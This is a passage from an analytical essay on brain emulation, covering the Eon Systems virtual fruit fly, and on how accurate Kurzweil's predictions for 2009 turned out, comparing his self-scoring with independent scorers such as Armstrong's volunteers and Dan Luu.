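A wiring diagram leaves out much of what scientists would need to know to copy a brain. Electron microscopes show where neurons connect, but reveal little about which chemicals they release, which receptors detect them or which ion channels the cells have. These determine how strongly one neuron affects another and how easily each one fires. Connections also change as an animal learns, and hormones and other chemicals alter how whole circuits behave. To find out which details matter, researchers want data on both wiring and neural activity from the same animal, but such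 data are extremely rare. Copying a brain therefore takes more understanding than Cannon supposed, though less than a full theory of how it thinks.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that finds food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats, and its chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in a brain model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. The program then reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain and passes their signals to controllers trained to imitate a real fly's movements. The model brain and virtual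 body exchange information every 15 milliseconds.

The company lists what is missing, including most learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The fly's vision is "decorative", because it barely affects what the fly does. The Carboncopies Foundation wants brain emulation to succeed, but its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* is blunter. It objects that the body model already has routines for walking and grooming, which the brain model only switches on, so almost any signal would look like fly behaviour.

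Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and made it walk using reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. Walking is therefore poor evidence that a brain model is accurate. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, as conceding that his own fly is "not a full blown copy". Better evidence came in 2024, when Shiu and others showed, without a virtual body, that a model based on the fly's wiring could predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. Wiring reveals some of what a brain does, though far from all of it.

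Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

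The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes the largest new human project, a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years. The scans measure blood flow and magnetic fields from outside the head. They may be enough to predict patterns of brain activity, but they cannot show how anyone's brain is wired, so by this standard the project is not an attempt at uploading.

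Dvorsky guessed in 2012 that people would program or emulate a human brain in 50 to 75 years, or possibly 100, and thought Kurzweil's date of 2030 was uncomfortably early. Four years before that date, researchers are still working towards a faithful emulation of a worm. Kurzweil's date therefore looks very unlikely for emulation, while Dvorsky's range, which starts in 2062, remains plausible.

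## Whether Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 came true

By 2012 some of Kurzweil's older predictions could be checked, although the dates for his forecasts about brains and human-level AI were still years away. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, probably the book that had convinced Knapp as a law student, describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In March 2012 Knapp reviewed the predictions for 2009 on his Forbes blog and found most of them wrong. The surviving accounts of his review don't give the number of predictions he judged or his method of choosing them.

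### Growth and falling prices

The New Atlantis reprinted one of Knapp's verdicts in full, on Kurzweil's economic forecast. Kurzweil had written that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion. He expected that by 2009 prices would be falling in other industries, as they had for decades in the computer industry, because nearly every industry would depend on ever cheaper computing. Knapp called the prediction "Wrong in every way." He wrote that the technology bubble burst soon after Kurzweil made it, and that a decade of stagnation followed. He added that more and better computing arguably made possible the financial instruments that caused the crash.

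That goes too far. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, gives the American figures:

| | 1999 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output, in 2005 dollars | $10.8 trillion | $13.0 trillion | +20% |
| Output per person, in 2005 dollars | $38,592 | $42,247 | +9% |
| Price level (2005 = 100) | 86.8 | 109.8 | +27% |

The economy expanded over the decade, with output falling only in 2009. But output per person grew by less than 1 per cent a year, which is a poor result for a prediction about accelerating returns, and the forecast of falling prices was wrong.

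Kurzweil doesn't score the passage Knapp quoted, but he scores two similar ones from the same book. He marks "continuous economic expansion" as correct because he had added "despite occasional corrections". He marks as partially correct a prediction that economists would come to welcome falling prices, arguing that they ignore how much better products have become. By his estimate, $100 of electronics in 2009 could do a thousand times as much as the same amount bought in 1999. This is fair for electronics, but the passage Knapp quoted was about prices in the rest of the economy.

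### Kurzweil's reply

Knapp published Kurzweil's reply on his blog. In it, Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions (86 per cent) as correct or "essentially correct". He also argued that when he wrote the book, people had thought ideas such as self-driving cars were crazy and centuries away. The New Atlantis thought he made a few good points but advised readers to be skeptical of the tally, because Kurzweil cited a detailed report on his accuracy without mentioning that he had written it. Five years later, when Fortune (2017) asked whether technology was changing as fast as he had predicted, he cited a 150-page paper that found 78 per cent of his predictions correct "exactly to the year", again without mentioning that he had written it.

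Kurzweil's argument about self-driving cars is better than his tally. Someone who expects a development in ten years is much closer than someone who expects it in several centuries if it arrives in twenty-five years. That doesn't make the prediction for 2009 true, but it matters in a dispute with Knapp, who put human-level AI centuries away.

### Critics on Kurzweil's own side

Some people who expected a singularity had criticized these predictions before Knapp did. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who had co-founded the Singularity Institute, listed about thirty of them in *Disappointment in the Future* with a year still to go and thought it was "not looking good". He warned readers not to conclude that technological progress must be slow. He argued instead that Kurzweil had added too many details, each of which gave a prediction another way to fail. If a prediction has five parts, each with an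 independent 80 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

Anissimov, who argued with Knapp about AI in 2011, published his own criticism of Kurzweil's predictions in January 2010. The science journalist John Rennie describes Anissimov's criticism and Kurzweil's reply in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed, and wrote that he had not yet seen Kurzweil "straight-up admit that he was wrong". Kurzweil objected that the book contained 108 predictions for that year. He counted 89 as entirely correct, 13 as essentially correct (meaning that they would come true within a few years), 3 as partially correct, 2 as about ten years off, and 1 as wrong, though he said it had been a joke.

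Kurzweil was right that seven failed predictions cannot show how often he was wrong. The same objection may apply to Knapp's review, depending on how he chose his examples. But Kurzweil's own count of his predictions changed. By October 2010 he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book, and marked 17 of them as partially correct and 3 as wrong.

### The scores

Independent scorers gave Kurzweil much lower marks. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer judged at least ten statements in a random order, and one judged all 172. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They also had to consider whether it would have been useful to someone planning ahead in 1999, not just whether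 it looked impressive in hindsight.

The volunteers made 531 judgements: 27 per cent true, 15 per cent weakly true, 14 per cent weakly false, 32 per cent false and 11 per cent impossible to classify. Giving each of the nine volunteers equal weight changed the figures by only about a percentage point. A second group, recruited through the site Youtopia, was harsher. It judged 30 per cent of the statements at least weakly true and 57 per cent at least weakly false, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's earlier post on the forum LessWrong. This group's work was less rigorous because it was not randomised or blinded.

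In 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil's predictions their lowest score. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the figure of 86 per cent in an article that cited Wikipedia's list of the predictions. Luu read the article, graded the list and found "a somewhat lower accuracy of 7%".

| Scorer | What they scored | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
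| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers for Armstrong and colleagues | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same statements | 30% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, not limited to 2009 | 7% |

The nine volunteers' score is the most reliable of these for 2009, because they judged a random selection and had not made the predictions themselves. Luu's list covers other years and books, so his 7 per cent doesn't contradict it. He also gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, so Kurzweil looks fairly typical of the futurists Luu could score.

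Knapp's verdict that most of the predictions failed is therefore roughly right. The volunteers rated predictions false or weakly false in 46 per cent of their judgements, which is slightly short of a majority, but Knapp's verdict is far closer to that count than Kurzweil's claim that 86 per cent of the predictions were correct.

### How the same prediction can pass or fail

Much of the gap comes from how ordinary words are defined. Kurzweil marks as correct his prediction that people mainly use portable computers, citing figures that show laptops starting to outsell desktops. He also marks as correct his prediction that most portable computers have no keyboard. Laptops have keyboards, so here he counts music players, cameras and phones. Under this broader definition both predictions come true, but they are less impressive, since people already carried mobile phones in 1999. For his prediction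 that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies, he suggests counting each processor core as a separate computer.

Kurzweil also predicted that translating telephones, which let speakers of different languages understand each other, would be "commonly used" in 2009. He had been demonstrating a prototype since 2008, and phone apps that could do this went on sale in the second half of 2009. People who think a prototype or a product on sale is enough will mark the prediction true, but its wording requires common use. Kurzweil replied that "commonly used" doesn't mean ubiquitous. That is correct, but apps that had been on sale for only a few months could hardly have been in common use.

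Kurzweil similarly pointed to image sensors and a few other products to defend his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. Rennie called such chips a niche product and cited a market forecast that they would make up only about 6 per cent of the non-memory semiconductor market even in 2015.

Predictions that were off by a few years are harder to judge. Kurzweil had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. A Newsweek article quoted by Gizmodo called many of his predictions "wildly, laughably wrong". In a reply posted by the Foresight Institute, Kurzweil said that the supercomputer prediction was only a few years off, because IBM was building such a machine for 2012. By his own account, that machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest supercomputer running in late 2010. When performance doubles every year,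 a machine that is three years late means the prediction was off by a factor of eight, so a short delay can mean a large error in speed. The volunteers' extra two years would not have saved the prediction, but Kurzweil's more generous allowance would have.

In the same reply, Kurzweil conceded that his prediction about speech-to-text machines for deaf people "is not true today", though he expected them soon. This is at least close to the kind of admission Anissimov had wanted.

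The score also depends on how the text is divided into statements. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads, on which a car would lock on to sensors in the highway and drive itself while its owner relaxed, but said local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treated these as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. On that marking, Kurzweil scores 50 per cent for the passage, although the technology he predicted did not arrive. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they rely mainly on sensors in the car, not in the road, so part of the prediction is wrong even if its lateness is ignored.

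Several of the mistakes also had the same cause. At least five of the roughly thirty predictions on Yudkowsky's list depended on good speech recognition, including those about dictation, translating telephones and machines for deaf people. They all failed when speech recognition arrived late. Counting them as five failures mostly counts one mistake five times, just as predictions of faster laptops, phones and supercomputers are mostly one prediction about chips.

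Even readers of the same list disagreed about how many of Kurzweil's predictions had come true. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post gave him 9 out of 31 on a generous reading and 2 out of 31 on a strict one. Another gave him 6 out of 7 for purely technical predictions, but 5 out of 24 for those that also depended on how people behaved.

### What the record says about 2029

That last difference is one reason his gadget predictions are weak evidence about Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. Several commenters pointed out that he often foresaw what engineers could build and then assumed that everyone would want it. Dictation software was quite accurate by 2008, for example, but most people still preferred to type. Consumer demand for products such as a computer in an earring has little to do with how soon a machine can do a person's job.

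Kurzweil's record on software has also changed. In 2008 a commenter thought his hardware forecasts were good and his software forecasts far too optimistic, because he had underestimated how much work the brain does to understand speech. About twelve years later, a commenter under *Assessing Kurzweil* thought nearly the opposite, because live captions and translation apps had become practical within the previous few years, while carbon-nanotube chips were nowhere in sight. In 2012 Knapp could reasonably have treated the failed speech and language forecasts as a warning about AI, but they were a poor guide to how long the technology would be delayed.

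Still, Kurzweil's record should affect how much readers trust his forecasts. He mostly errs by predicting things too soon, and his longer forecasts seem to be worse. According to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), volunteers judged more than half of his predictions for that year strongly wrong. Luu blames Kurzweil's habit of extending exponential curves without looking at what drives them, and of rounding up the numbers. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual rise would be more than a year. Luu puts the actual increase at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

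Armstrong and colleagues are more favourable, finding 42 per cent impressive for such specific predictions and taking it as support for Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing. They see much less support for extending his law to biological evolution and the rest of history, where an asteroid or a plague could have changed the dates. They worry most about his self-assessment, because a forecaster who counts his failures as successes cannot learn much from them. They conclude that people should trust his model more than his judgement. For AI, this is only partly reassuring, because the model covers computing power but not software.

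Kurzweil's record therefore supports moving his date back somewhat, but not by centuries. A reader who returned to Yudkowsky's list in 2023 thought its predictions were about twenty years too early. If Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is off by the same amount, it would arrive in 2049, later than many forecasters now expect.

A fairer test would need a probability for each prediction, as a commenter told Yudkowsky in 2008, and someone else's forecasts of the same events for comparison. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average of (p − o)² over all predictions, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25.

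Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate his real score. Excluding the judgements the volunteers could not classify, they rated about 48 per cent of his statements true or weakly true. If he had been 95 per cent sure of every statement, he would have scored 0.47, where lower is better. A sceptic who gave every statement a 10 per cent chance would have done only slightly better, at 0.40. Someone who gave every statement a 50 per cent chance would have done much better than either.

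Comparing Kurzweil with other people is just as important, because some predictions are easy. Rennie notes that admirers praise Kurzweil for predicting in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks, although the French were already doing so on almost three million terminals in 1987. Luu scored the economist Bryan Caplan at 100 per cent, mostly because Caplan made very conservative predictions and bet against rash ones. One LessWrong reader remembered marking which predictions seemed believable in the margins of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while in high school. Those notes would have made a good comparison, and the reader promised to look for the book.

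Sceptics' predictions need testing too, but they are often hard to test because they have no dates. Luu tested those of a prominent critic of the AI industry in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026). Zitron had said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose by 22 per cent the following year. Knapp's forecast spans centuries, so it is much harder to disprove than Kurzweil's predictions for 2009.

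Kurzweil has accepted one test of his predictions that has most of the right features. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, under detailed rules they negotiated in advance. Kurzweil also made a film in which an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. In that case, he wrote, Kapor would win the money, but his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". This defence would settle a dated bet no better than his excuses for 2009, but it is quite a reasonable answer to someone who expected the wait to last for centuries.
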